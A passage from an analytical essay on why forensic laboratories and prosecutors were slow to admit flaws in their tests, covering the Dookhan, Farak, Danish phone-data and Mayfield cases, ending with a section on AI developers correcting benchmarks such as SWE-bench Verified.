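| Rule | Whom the laboratory must tell | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | The customer, where necessary | Loss of accreditation |
| Texas law | The Texas Forensic Science Commission, about professional negligence or misconduct | A public investigation, or loss of state accreditation or an analyst's license |
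| Statutory code for England and Wales | The Forensic Science Regulator, about failures that could cause a miscarriage of justice | An order to stop the work until the laboratory fixes the problem |

Accreditation has a mixed record. Colorado's laboratory opened a quality review in 2018, recorded what Woods had done and listed corrective actions, much as the standard requires. But the review took almost three years and never reached the older cases. The standard leaves a laboratory to judge how serious its own problem is, and Colorado's judged badly. In Washington, the accrediting body imposed a real penalty, but only after prosecutors had investigated.

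The Texas commission, which lawmakers created in 2005, has seven scientists, a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. The commission publishes its reports, so a laboratory cannot settle a problem privately with the police. In 2016, its auditors found that the Austin police department's laboratory had used a scientifically unsupported method to interpret DNA mixtures, and the department closed the DNA section. The duty to report might not have exposed this flaw, because staff who believe in a method don't see using it as negligence.

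A commission also depends on whoever appoints it. In 2009, Governor Rick Perry replaced three of the Texas commission's members two days before it was due to hear an expert criticize the arson evidence that had helped convict Cameron Todd Willingham. The state had executed Willingham in 2004, while Perry was governor.

The British statutory code took effect only in October 2023, so it is too new to judge. A regulator has set standards for forensic science since 2008 but had no legal power to enforce them until Parliament passed a law in 2021. The best-known British disclosure came before that, in 2017, when Randox Testing Services, a private company that tested blood and other samples for police, reported that staff had manipulated data. Police forces had to review more than 10,000 test results, and courts later overturned some drug-driving convictions. The company had strong commercial reasons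 not to disclose the manipulation, and the regulator could not yet have forced it to.

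## The case against reopening every past decision

A laboratory that reports a flaw, as Randox did, may set off a review of thousands of decisions, many of them sound. Some prosecutors and judges therefore argue that the state should reopen only the decisions that the flaw could have changed. If they are right, an organization that says little about a minor flaw may be sparing other people trouble as well as protecting itself.

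### What restraint protects

A flaw can be serious and still make no difference to a particular case. Suppose a chemist reports that a bag of powder is cocaine without testing it. If a police officer's field test had already come back positive, and the owner had told the officer it was cocaine, prosecutors could probably have won without the chemist's report.

Reopening such a case still takes work. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), private lawyers paid by the state to represent poor defendants could bill at most 1,650 hours a year, at $53 an hour in the lower courts. If 20,000 people each needed ten hours of a lawyer's time (an invented figure), the work would occupy 121 lawyers for a year and cost $10.6 million. Those lawyers would have less time for new cases, and some crime victims would see old cases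 reopened.

Overturning convictions en masse can hurt defendants, because prosecutors can usually try them again. Massachusetts prosecutors argued that it would be unfair to impose this risk on people who had not asked for relief, since those people would have to return to court and could face arrest if they failed to appear. Many had served their sentences and might regard the case as "a closed chapter in their lives."

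Warnings about a test can also do harm, especially if the test turns out to be sound. Courts may throw out accurate results while scientists investigate, and a laboratory that has to announce every suspicion may discourage its staff from raising any. Even a justified warning affects accurate results along with inaccurate ones. Massachusetts prosecutors gave up most breath-test readings from almost eight years, including many that were probably right, although Judge Brennan had found the machine itself sound.

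### The harmless-error test

Under the harmless-error test, courts let a conviction stand despite a mistake at trial if the mistake did not affect the outcome. In *Chapman v. California* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that when a mistake violates the defendant's constitutional rights, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the mistake did not contribute to the verdict. Once the ordinary appeals are over, the defendant usually has to show that the mistake mattered.

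It makes a great difference who has to prove what. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the jury would have acquitted without the flawed evidence. If the state has to rule out any effect beyond a reasonable doubt, the defendant wins. If the defendant has to show that an acquittal was more likely than not, the state wins. (Colorado's prosecutors and the ACLU disagree about this burden in the Woods case.)

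Judges can also disagree about the same evidence. When John Ausby challenged his 1972 murder conviction, the government conceded that an FBI examiner had given false testimony about hairs but argued that the other evidence was strong enough without it. The trial court agreed, but in 2019 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction because the testimony could have affected the jury.

The other evidence may also be weaker than it looks. In the University of Virginia School of Law's *Bad Hair*, Brandon Garrett describes the 1980 trial of Santae Tribble, a 17-year-old accused of murdering a man outside the victim's home in Washington. A police informant said Tribble had admitted being involved, while several witnesses said he had been at his mother's home in Maryland. An FBI analyst testified that hairs from the killer's stocking mask matched Tribble's. The prosecutor told jurors there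 was perhaps one chance in 10 million that the hair was someone else's.

A court could later have ruled the hair testimony harmless by pointing to the informant. But in 2012, DNA tests showed that none of the 13 hairs came from Tribble and that at least one came from a dog. By then, he had served his sentence. Without the DNA results, a judge would have had to guess how the jury weighed the informant against the alibi, and whether it would have believed the informant without the hair testimony.

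### Wrong testimony and wrong conclusions

The FBI's review of hair cases supports part of the argument for restraint, because it counted overstated testimony, not false matches. Cole and colleagues, writing for the National Registry of Exonerations, explain that a very high rate of erroneous testimony is compatible with any rate of false matches. A defendant can also be guilty even if the examiner was wrong about the hair.

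Most of the 257 defendants whose trials included overstatements have not been exonerated. The registry had recorded 125 exonerations since 1989 in which hair comparison contributed to the conviction, and FBI analysts had testified in only 19 of them. These figures do not show that the remaining defendants are guilty, and the review did not count how many were innocent. Because the FBI never published the case names, outsiders cannot find out how many defendants never learned of the errors.

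The registry's data also show that reopening only the cases in which an examiner overstated a match would miss many wrongful convictions. Among the exoneration cases with state or local examiners, 61 percent involved testimony that would have met the FBI's standard. Innocent people went to prison after an expert said only that a hair was "consistent with" theirs or "could have" come from them.

Kevin Richardson was one of five teenagers wrongly convicted of attacking a jogger in New York's Central Park. An expert testified that hairs found on Richardson could have come from the victim, but the prosecutor told the jury that two of them matched hers. After DNA evidence cast doubt on the convictions, an FBI unit chief said the hairs had not been suitable for comparison. A reviewer who checked only the expert's wording would have found nothing wrong.

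Reopening only some decisions therefore requires a way to tell which cases matter, and the obvious way missed some of the worst ones. Missing them does serious harm. The 125 exonerated people spent an average of more than 15 years in prison.

### Why case-by-case review failed in the Dookhan cases

Massachusetts chemist Annie Dookhan confessed in August 2012 that for two or three years she had grouped drug samples that looked alike, tested a few and reported the same result for all of them. She had also contaminated some negative samples to make them test positive. She said she might not be able to tell which cases she had handled properly, so even her honest testimony might not have settled whether a particular result was sound.

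The state's high court responded cautiously. In 2014, it let defendants rely on a presumption of serious misconduct if Dookhan had signed the drug certificate in their case before they pleaded guilty. They still had to show a reasonable probability that they would have gone to trial if they had known of the misconduct. In 2015, the court declined to dismiss all the cases at once. It also removed one reason not to seek a new trial by ruling that nobody who won one could face a more serious charge or a harsher sentence than before.

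This approach let people challenge their convictions, but only if they knew that Dookhan had tested their drugs. Prosecutors did not finish listing the cases until May 2016. Their lists contained more than 20,000 people and 24,000 cases.

In September 2016, prosecutors sent defendants about 21,000 letters. The envelopes came from "RG/2 Claims Administration LLC" in Philadelphia, which made them easy to mistake for junk mail. The letters did not explain that poor defendants could get a free lawyer or that the court had already presumed misconduct in their cases. A Spanish translation described overturning a conviction with a word for moving out of a building, and it made the court clerk sound like a violent criminal. The post office returned more than a quarter of the letters undelivered.

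By late October, defendants had filed only 20 motions. Prosecutors had moved to drop another 175 cases, all in one county. They argued that the low response showed few people wanted their cases reopened, and that requiring people to come forward respected their "self-determination." The state's public defender agency, the Committee for Public Counsel Services (CPCS, 2016), replied that prosecutors were shifting the burden of the state's failure onto its victims and presenting this as the victims' choice.

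Nobody could tell from the response rate who wanted to forget about their case, as some people surely did, and who never received the letter or could not understand it. The court was skeptical of the prosecutors' explanation because a drug conviction can lead to deportation and can make someone lose housing, student aid or a job long after the sentence ends. Justice Barbara Lenk wrote that the state had dealt with fewer than 2,000 of the cases in more than five years.

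### Making the state choose which cases to defend

In *Bridgeman*, decided in January 2017, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court again refused to dismiss every case. It thought most defendants could still get a fair trial, since a chemist could retest the drugs or prosecutors could use other evidence. It also noted that some people had already won new trials and then pleaded guilty again or been convicted at trial. Those people could fairly complain if everyone who had waited got a permanent dismissal.

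Instead, the court gave prosecutors 90 days to sort the cases into three lists:

- people who had pleaded guilty before Dookhan signed their certificate, whom the court's presumption did not cover;
- convictions that the prosecutors agreed to give up permanently;
- convictions that they wanted to keep.

For every conviction on the third list, prosecutors had to certify that they could prove what the drug was without relying on Dookhan. They could use a new laboratory test, a positive field test, or a specific admission the defendant made before Dookhan signed the certificate. They also had to pay for a proper notice to each of these defendants, so every case they gave up reduced the bill. Defendants still on the list could ask for a lawyer by ticking a box on a form and mailing it back.

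The Suffolk County District Attorney (2017) welcomed the decision as confirmation that prosecutors are "best situated to assess the viability of their cases." Justice Geraldine Hines, who wanted to dismiss all the cases, dissented partly because the plan relied on prosecutors to give up cases voluntarily, which they had been free to do for years. She also thought they could not check so many cases in 90 days.

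Prosecutors met the deadline. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *First Report of the Special Master* (2017) recorded that they had agreed to give up more than 21,500 of slightly fewer than 22,000 cases. The court dismissed 21,587, according to its announcement, *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017). Prosecutors gave up about 98 percent of the cases when they had to act, whereas fewer than 1 percent of largely the same cases moved when defendants had to act.

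The 98 percent of defendants whose convictions were dropped may still have been guilty. An analysis by the ACLU of Massachusetts found that about 62 percent of the convictions were for possession alone, and nearly all the defendants had finished their sentences. A prosecutor could reasonably decide that such a case was not worth a new test, a letter and a hearing, even if the drugs were real. But the same reasoning weakens prosecutors' earlier claim that the public interest required keeping these convictions, since they defended them only while doing so took almost no work.

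### The records that state lawyers withheld about Sonja Farak

The court treated Sonja Farak's cases more harshly because this time state lawyers had hidden evidence about how long the misconduct had lasted.

Farak worked at a state drug laboratory in Amherst from 2004 until her arrest in January 2013. She began by drinking small amounts from a bottle of liquid methamphetamine that the laboratory kept as a reference sample. By early 2009, she had almost emptied it and began taking other drugs, including samples police had sent in. She replaced stolen crack cocaine with substances such as soap and candle wax, and changed the recorded weights of samples so that other chemists would not notice.

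The state attorney general's office, which prosecuted Farak, at first assumed she had been stealing for about six months. But police had found her mental health treatment records in her car, which showed she had admitted taking drugs from the laboratory and suggested she had done so since at least 2011. In February 2013, a police sergeant emailed the records to the prosecutor, Anne Kaczmarek, with the subject line "FARAK Admissions."

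Kaczmarek gave the records to Farak's own lawyer but not to the defendants who were challenging their convictions. When one of their lawyers, Luke Ryan, asked to see the evidence from the car, she told a colleague, Kris Foster, to refuse because it was not relevant to his case. Without having looked at the sergeant's file, Foster told Judge Jeffrey Kinder in writing that the office had disclosed every document in it.

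Kinder relied on the office's assurances and found that the misconduct had begun in July 2012, so he turned down people who had pleaded guilty before that summer. Ryan finally got to inspect the evidence in October 2014 and found the records. In 2015, the high court still relied on Kinder's findings when it decided that the known tampering was not a systemic problem. The court ordered the state to investigate properly if it wanted to remove the doubt.

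Two retired judges, one appointed by the attorney general and the other by a local district attorney, then looked into whether the state's lawyers had done anything wrong. In March 2016, they reported finding no evidence of misconduct. Another judge, Richard Carey, held a six-day hearing that December and concluded that Kaczmarek and Foster had committed a "fraud upon the court."

After Carey's ruling, prosecutors agreed to drop about 8,000 cases in which Farak had signed the certificate. They wanted to keep the convictions that relied on her colleagues' tests, which Carey had found reliable. The attorney general proposed a review of cases from the last seven months of Farak's employment, when, by her own admission, she tampered with her colleagues' samples. The defendants' lawyers wanted to dismiss every drug case the laboratory handled during her time there.

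In October 2018, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court took a middle course, dismissing all convictions based on drugs the laboratory had tested since the start of 2009, whoever the chemist was, and all methamphetamine convictions from Farak's entire time there. The court suspected that she had stolen from her colleagues' samples before 2012. She had described a few of those thefts in detail, but investigators could not match them to any sample in the laboratory's database.

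Marx represented defendants in the Dookhan litigation. *CPCS v. AG* (Marx, 2019) calls this remedy unprecedented and describes its beneficiaries as thousands of wrongfully convicted people. That description is accurate if it means that the state relied on tainted evidence, but many of these people probably did have illegal drugs. Defenders of restraint can fairly say that the court threw out many sound convictions, partly because nobody could still tell them from the bad ones. A proper investigation in 2013 might have allowed a narrower remedy that preserved more of the sound convictions.

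### Texas's law on discredited science

Massachusetts acted after individual chemists had broken the rules, but when the science changes, there may be no misconduct to presume. In 2013, Texas passed a law that lets people challenge a conviction using scientific evidence that was unavailable at their trial or that contradicts what the state's experts said. They have to show that they probably would not have been convicted if the new evidence had been presented at trial.

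The law helped Neal Robbins, who was serving a life sentence for murdering a toddler. The medical examiner had testified that the child had been suffocated but later decided that the cause of death was unknown. In 2011, the state's highest criminal court refused Robbins a new trial because the change of opinion did not prove that he was innocent or that the testimony was false. In 2014, it granted him one under the new law.

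Few others have had the same success. The Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing the death penalty, reported in 2024 that the court had ruled on 74 applications under the law. About a third came from people sentenced to death, and all of those had failed. Some applications may have been weak, but the law also does not require the state to look for affected cases. Prisoners must discover for themselves that the science has changed, find an expert and prove that the change would have mattered to the jury, much as Dookhan's defendants in Massachusetts once had to discover who had tested their drugs.

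### Who should decide whether a flaw is material?

The argument for restraint depends on someone correctly judging which flaws are material. If the organization that made the mistake decides, nobody else can check its judgment, because people who never hear about a flaw cannot challenge the decision to stay silent. The organization will hear complaints from courts and prosecutors if it discloses too much, but may hear none if it discloses too little.

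The organization may also lack the information to judge whether a flaw matters. Melissa O'Meara thought the failed breath-test worksheets had no bearing on any case, but she did not advise drivers on whether to plead guilty. Kaczmarek considered Farak's records irrelevant to Ryan's case, but Ryan knew when his clients had pleaded guilty and saw at once that the records undermined the July 2012 date that had defeated earlier challenges.

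For prosecutors, the law already separates disclosure from remedy. In its 2018 decision, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court said a prosecutor must turn over evidence that helps the defendant "without regard to its impact on the case." A court can then decide whether the evidence is important enough to change the outcome. Most of the burdens defenders of restraint describe, such as hearings and retrials, come from this second step. These burdens are good reasons to limit which cases a court reopens, but weaker reasons to withhold the flaw from the court.

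Defenders can reply that the people who run a test understand it best. A judge who sees hundreds of failed worksheets may not know that technicians repaired each machine before police used it. Judges also have a poor record of spotting bad science. Since 1993, the US Supreme Court has required federal judges to assess whether scientific evidence is valid before admitting it, but Sinha (2022), in *Radically Reimagining Forensic Evidence*, argues that this has done little to keep faulty forensic evidence out of criminal trials.

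This is a good reason to ask the laboratory for an explanation and to have scientists advise the court, but not to let the laboratory decide alone. Bringing in an outsider is not enough either, as the two retired judges' report showed. Whoever decides needs the original records, a list of the decisions that used the test, and the power to question the people involved. The office under investigation should not appoint that person.

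In *Bridgeman*, prosecutors gave up almost all of the convictions at issue, which they can cite as evidence that they can judge their own cases. But they did so after Dookhan's misconduct had become public and the court had set a deadline and required them to certify independent evidence for every conviction they kept. They had been free to give up those convictions for the previous four years, and most had stood.

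Defenders of restraint still have a point about small flaws, because reporting every misspelled label to a judge would make the important warnings harder to notice. A laboratory could record minor problems in a log that defense lawyers and outside scientists can read, and notify people individually only when a flaw might have changed a decision. The laboratory would still be the first to decide which flaws are minor, but others could see those decisions and object.

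## Which explanation fits the evidence

Laboratories in Massachusetts, Queensland and Colorado took years to admit problems with their tests. A good explanation of their silence should also account for two cases in which the admission came faster.

### Denmark's phone records

Danish police use phone records to find out whom a suspect called and which phones were near a crime. Phone companies send the records in different formats, so a unit of the national police converts them into a single format. Lentz and Sunde (2021), in *The use of historical call data records as evidence in the criminal justice system*, report that this processing introduced errors from 2010 until 2019. The digital rights group EDRi explained that one fault was in a timer, which sometimes sent investigators the converted file before the conversion had finished. If a phone had made five calls, the file might list only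 the first four.

Investigators asked about missing data in February, May, August and September 2018. The justice ministry later told parliament that the unit had attributed most such queries to user error or temporary technical problems and converted the data again. In November 2018, a review of the unsolved murder of Emilie Meng found gaps in the phone data, and three months later the police found gaps in the data for another unsolved murder. The police repaired the timer on March 8, 2019, and introduced a manual check.

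The ministry did not tell its minister for another 102 days. According to a chronology from Justitsministeriet (2019), a police director phoned a senior ministry official on March 13. At a meeting on April 26, the police said that the fault affected a limited number of cases and that a wrongful conviction was only a theoretical possibility, since data was missing rather than false. The official did not tell the minister, partly because the police had already fixed the timer and did not yet know how extensive the problem was.

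By June 4, the police had failed to work out which cases the fault had affected and decided to check all of the roughly 10,000 cases. The chief prosecutor wrote to defense lawyers and the courts' administration on June 13. The press reported on the letter on June 17, and that evening the minister texted the ministry's top official. The ministry did not brief the minister until the next day, after the defense lawyers had heard about the problem.

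Ministry officials held back from the political side of the matter during an election campaign from May 7 to June 5. The next minister, Nick Hækkerup, found no other sign that the election had affected events. He was harsher about how long the courts and defense lawyers had waited. His follow-up letter to parliament, Justitsministeriet's *Opfølgning på teledata-sagen* (2019), also recorded that the police conceded they had focused for too long on the technical repair and on big unsolved cases.

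The police found more errors as they went through old files. In August they discovered that the system had converted the coordinates of some phone masts wrongly, so a record could put a phone in the wrong place. On August 18, the chief prosecutor barred phone data from trials and some detention hearings for two months, according to *Redegørelse om teledatasagen* (2019), the joint account by the police and prosecutors. The Saudi Gazette reported that the authorities released 32 people from prison or pretrial detention. The national police chief resigned that December, according to CPH Post's *Danish Data Protection Agency slams National Police for breaching data protection laws* (2021).

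The authorities had expected to review about 10,700 cases. By January 2021, an independent group had overseen checks of the roughly 5,000 it had prioritized, and Justitsministeriet announced that none gave grounds for asking to reopen a conviction. The minister then planned to ask the group to stop. The result is weaker evidence about the lower-priority cases, though those were presumably less likely to matter. It also means that the 32 people who left custody were not necessarily innocent.

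### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid on March 11, 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI ran it through a database that returned the 20 most similar prints, and an examiner matched it to one belonging to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed. On April 13, the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared Mayfield's prints with the one from the bag and reached a negative result. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to explain the match, and on May 6 it arrested Mayfield.

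An expert appointed by the court agreed with the FBI on May 19. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI examined Daoud's prints and withdrew its match on May 24, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. By then Mayfield had spent two weeks in jail. The FBI had kept to its conclusion for five weeks after another laboratory disagreed, but changed it within five days of learning of a better match.

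At first the FBI looked only for causes specific to this case. It blamed the quality of the digital image, which the inspector general later ruled out as a cause. The three FBI examiners wrote that they should have declared the print unusable, although their colleagues used the same print to identify Daoud. A panel of outside experts met at the FBI Laboratory for two days and could not take the documents away. Stacey (2005) wrote in *Report on the Erroneous Fingerprint Individualization in the Madrid Train Bombing Case* that the panel concluded the method was appropriate but the examiners had applied it badly.

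The inspector general disagreed with this diagnosis. Four experienced examiners, counting the court's expert, had made the same mistake, and the three at the FBI had not broken any explicit rule. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses* found that the governing documents were vague and 11 pages long. They did not stop an examiner from looking at the suspect's print and then "finding" the same features in a blurred print from the crime scene. The FBI's examiners had marked five features that did not exist on Daoud's finger.

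The FBI's first look-back was also narrow. It covered 16 fingerprints that had reached the laboratory only as digital images, about 1 percent of its identifications from database searches. After the inspector general asked for more, the FBI rechecked 174 identifications that rested on a single print and found no errors, according to DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). It also rewrote its procedures and ran a study in which 99.8 percent of the matches examiners declared were correct. These later tests supported the method, but the FBI had described the problem as one bad case before it had checked.

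### Twelve cases compared

If an organization never plainly admitted a flaw, the table gives the date when someone else exposed it. "First warning" means the earliest known point when someone in the organization had reason to suspect the flaw.

| Case | Decisions or people affected | First warning | Public admission | Delay | Who forced it | Whom the error favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI hair comparison | About 3,000 cases open to review | 1985 | 2015 | 30 years | DNA exonerations and the press | Prosecution |
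| Queensland, Project 13 | 103,187 samples | By 2007 | 2023 | About 16 years | Public inquiry | Suspects |
| Colorado, Missy Woods | At least 1,045 cases | 2014 | Late 2023 | About 9 years | An intern | Either side |
| Massachusetts breath tests | About 27,000 people | 2011 | 2018 | 7 years | Defense lawyers and a judge | Prosecution |
| Illinois THC tests | Over 2,200 cases | 2021 | No notice to those affected by March 2026 | About 5 years so far | Reporters and a prosecutor | Prosecution |
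| Queensland DNA threshold | About 4,400 samples in 2021 alone | January 2018 | September 2022 | Almost 5 years | Staff, a police inspector and an inquiry | Suspects |
| FBI bullet lead | About 2,500 cases | 2004 | 2007 | 3 years | Outside scientists and the press | Prosecution |
| Annie Dookhan | Over 20,000 people | By 2010 | 2012 | At least 2 years | State police | Prosecution |
| Sonja Farak's treatment records | About 16,000 convictions | February 2013 | October 2014 | 20 months | A defense lawyer | Prosecution |
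| Danish phone data | About 10,700 cases | November 2018 | June 2019 | 7 months | A murder review, then prosecutors | Either side |
| Motherisk | Over 16,000 people | October 2014 | March 2015 | 5 months | An appeal court | Child-protection agencies |
| Brandon Mayfield | One person | April 2004 | May 2004 | 6 weeks | Spanish police | Prosecution |

Some of these start dates are late, which makes the delays look shorter. Denmark's delay would more than double if it were counted from the first queries in 2018, and parents had disputed Motherisk's results long before an appeal court did.

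If laboratories bury flaws to please their customers, the flaws that hurt police should come out soonest. The Danish case fits, because police there went looking for flaws when they lacked leads in murder cases. But the two flaws that most clearly helped suspects took almost five and about 16 years to come out, while the eight that favored prosecutors or child-protection agencies took a median of about two and a half years. Both slow cases come from the same Queensland laboratory, so they hardly count as separate evidence.

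### Was the silence chosen?

Fear of the consequences of admitting a flaw can explain silence only if somebody knew about the flaw and decided to keep quiet. The same is usually true of dependence on customers. Sincere belief in the method and lost warnings can lead to silence without anyone deciding to hide the flaw.

Emails are good evidence that a warning arrived. The police sergeant's message about Sonja Farak's admissions shows that the prosecutor had the records in February 2013, but not whether she understood what they would mean for people who had pleaded guilty before 2012. A lack of emails proves even less, since someone who wants to hide a problem has good reason not to write about it.

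Memories are weaker evidence, as two accounts of the Danish phone call of March 13 show. According to Justitsministeriet, the police director recalled telling the ministry official that the conversion system had lost data in a large investigation and that other cases had errors too. The ministry's chronology mentions only an error in a police computer system. Each account suits the side that gave it. A draft police memo from four days later, described by Justitsministeriet, already listed several affected cases and five possible sources of error besides the timer. The memo doesn't settle what anyone said on the phone, but it shows that the police had grounds to suspect a wider problem when they spoke of a "limited number" of cases in April.

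An inquiry can compare testimony with documents, but its conclusions depend on who runs it and what evidence they can demand. In the Farak cases, two retired judges found no misconduct by the state's lawyers, but another judge found fraud. Walter Sofronoff's finding that Cathie Allen lied about the DNA threshold carries more weight because he heard her defense, but he still had to infer her reasons for lying.

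The best evidence of a deliberate choice is a false answer to a direct question. Allen gave police a false answer about retesting, and the Massachusetts breath-test office falsely told a court that it had produced every worksheet. But a false answer can also come from carelessness, as when Kris Foster vouched for the Farak file without looking at it.

Occasionally the records show that checks stopped without anyone deciding to stop them. After the Mayfield error, the Justice Department began sending the FBI Laboratory a monthly list of prisoners facing execution so it could recheck any fingerprint evidence. The lists stopped in February 2008. The inspector general found that the employee who prepared them had gone on leave and nobody had taken over. Laboratory staff asked why the lists had stopped and got no reply. The states and the federal government executed 144 people before the FBI caught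 up on the missing reviews, which found no errors. An outsider who knew only that the checks had stopped might reasonably have suspected a cover-up.

### Does more reliance bring more concealment?

If flaws become harder to admit as more decisions rely on a test, the largest cases should have the longest delays. Eleven of the twelve cases have a usable total (the figure for the DNA threshold covers only one year). The correlation between their ranks by size and by delay is about 0.2, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Without Mayfield, the correlation falls to about zero. If the hair cases count as all 21,000 comparisons instead of the 3,000 open to review, it rises to about 0.5. The correlation depends too much on which cases are included and how they are counted to be good evidence either way.

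Better counting would not solve the main difficulty, which is that nobody can include a flaw that has never come to light. Suppose that 100 lightly used tests and 100 heavily used tests each have a flaw, and that organizations bury half the flaws in both groups. Lawyers and reporters pay more attention to the heavily used tests. They expose 60 percent of the buried flaws there and only 10 percent in the other group. (All of these numbers are invented.)

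| | Flaws admitted | Flaws buried | Burials exposed | Apparent share buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly used tests | 50 | 50 | 5 | 9 percent |
| Heavily used tests | 50 | 50 | 30 | 38 percent |

The public record would show 5 burials among 55 known flaws in the first group and 30 among 80 in the second. Reliance would seem to encourage concealment, even though it had only attracted attention. Scrutiny distorts the delays in the other direction, because it brings flaws in heavily used tests to light sooner. That could hide a real tendency to conceal them.

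Fingerprinting gives an idea of how many errors may be missing from the public record. *More Than Zero* (Cole, 2005) examined the false matches that had become public. There had been 22 since 1920, according to the announcement from Cole's university, *Study of faulty fingerprints debunks forensic science 'zero error' claim* (2005). Cole estimated that American examiners might make as many as a thousand false matches a year, though that figure could be far off. Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about examiners, told the inspector general that he had come across 25 to 30 false matches in that time, according to *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*. That is more than the 22 that became public over eight decades, although some cases may be in both counts. Mayfield's case might never have come to light if the print had come from a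 burglary and no foreign police force had been looking for its real owner.

Comparing a single case over time avoids some of these problems, because the organization and the people watching it stay roughly the same. The Massachusetts breath-test office was as secretive at the start as it was years later. In Denmark, the police became more open as the problem grew. They told the ministry in April that it affected a limited number of cases, and defense lawyers got a letter nine days after the number reached 10,000. This counts against the simplest form of the admission-cost model. The Danish police may also have had a practical reason to be more open, since nobody can check 10,000 cases without involving prosecutors across the country, and a secret shared by so many people is hard to keep.

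The FBI's conduct over Mayfield fits the model better. Within days of seeing Daoud's prints, the FBI admitted the wrong match, which put one case in doubt. It was slower to examine its method, where admitting a weakness would have put about 1,200 database identifications in doubt, and it checked 16 of them. But examiners who sincerely trusted their method would have done the same, and when the FBI checked more cases, it found nothing it had reason to hide.

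### Is admission as costly as organizations fear?

Admitting a flaw in an evaluation can damage the organization's reputation and create the work of reopening decisions that relied on it. Studies of scientists and hospitals suggest that people may overestimate the damage to reputation, at least when they report a mistake themselves.

In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu and colleagues (2013) studied scientists who had to retract a paper. They compared citations to each scientist's earlier papers with citations to similar papers by other people. After a retraction, the earlier papers lost an average of 6.9 percent of their citations a year. When the scientists had reported the error themselves, there was no such loss.

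This does not prove that admitting their errors protected these scientists. Scientists who report their own errors have usually made honest mistakes, while many other retractions involve fraud, and readers may be reacting to that difference. Losing citations is also a mild penalty compared with what a laboratory manager faces. A retraction seldom leads to prison, and courts don't have to reopen the decisions that readers of the paper made.

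In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors, apologizing and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared the years before and after the program was fully in place. New claims per 100,000 patient encounters fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month (36 percent), and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 (65 percent). The hospitals' liability costs also fell.

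Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later part of that period, and the study had no comparison hospital, so the program may account for only part of the improvement. Michigan's hospitals also employed their own doctors and insured themselves, so the organization that disclosed an error also saved the legal fees. A crime laboratory pays for few of the appeals that follow a mistake, so it saves little if there are fewer of them. A doctor who admits an error usually deals with one family, whereas a flaw in a method can involve thousands of people at once. Neither study therefore provides much evidence about the cost of reopening decisions.

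The two quick admissions suggest that the damage from admitting a flaw varies a great deal. Denmark's police chief lost his job, but the review found no conviction to reopen. Deloitte, the consulting firm that examined the conversion errors, had judged that a very large share of them made no practical difference, though it did not assess their effect on criminal cases. After the Mayfield error, the FBI cleared two of the examiners to return to casework within three months and then gave them poor performance ratings. By 2011, every federal appeals court that had considered fingerprint evidence had accepted it, although a few trial judges had cited the error when limiting or excluding such testimony. Managers who expected an admission to discredit the whole field would have been wrong, though the hair examiners' managers would have been right to expect it to lead to thousands of reviews.

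### Different explanations for different stages

Which explanation fits best depends more on the stage than on the case. Sincere belief that a flawed method works usually best explains why it enters use, as with hair comparison and bullet-lead analysis. Project 13 is an exception, because pressure to clear a backlog explains that decision better.

Warnings that don't reach the people in charge explain much of what happens after someone notices a flaw. The Danish queries in 2018 went no further than the unit that converted the data, and the Colorado review of Missy Woods that year never reached the bureau's director.

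Once a manager understands the flaw, fear of the consequences becomes more important. The clearest examples are Allen's false answers and the Washington managers' attempts to change their own examiners' conclusions about a gun. The evidence is also weakest at this stage, because the explanation depends on motives, and most of what is known about those comes from investigators' judgments.

Dependence on customers matters most after the flaw is public. Prosecutors largely decided which of Woods's cases to retest, and Massachusetts prosecutors dropped most of Dookhan's cases only when the high court set a deadline. The Danish police first repaired what they needed for their own murder investigations, and the courts and defense lawyers had to wait.

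Researchers would need to see flaws that laboratories fixed promptly, as well as the scandals, to find out how common each pattern is. Accredited laboratories already keep records of faulty work. If many of them shared those records, researchers could check whether flaws that affected more decisions took longer to become known outside the laboratory after they were discovered. The records would still omit flaws that laboratories never wrote down, so outside scientists would also have to retest a random sample of methods.

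A fault that affects many laboratories at once would allow a sharper test. Suppose a manufacturer tells 200 laboratories on the same day that its instrument has been giving wrong readings, and researchers record how long each laboratory takes to tell the people affected. If fear of reopened cases keeps laboratories quiet, those with the most affected cases should take longest, even after allowing for how closely lawyers watch them. If warnings get lost inside the laboratory, the delay should grow with the number of people between the technician who opens the letter and the person who can act on it. If staff sincerely believe their results are sound, they should wait until they have seen the fault in those results. If laboratories protect their customers, those that work for the police should be quicker to report wrong readings that helped clear suspects than wrong readings that helped convict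 them.

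## How AI developers have handled flaws in their evaluations

In 2026, AI developers and the groups that write their tests publicly admitted several serious flaws, though no court or public inquiry had forced them to. Correcting a benchmark takes less work than reopening thousands of convictions. Some of the flaws had also made models look weaker than they were, so correcting them was good for business.

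### SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks built from real software bugs. A model reads a description of the problem and writes a fix without seeing the tests, and it succeeds only if its code passes all of them.

AI companies soon began quoting their scores on the benchmark when they launched new models. As part of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also tracked the skills the benchmark measured.

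OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified to correct flaws in the original SWE-bench, from 2023. Some of the original tasks were vague or had tests that rejected correct answers, which could make models look less capable than they were. OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that seemed sound.

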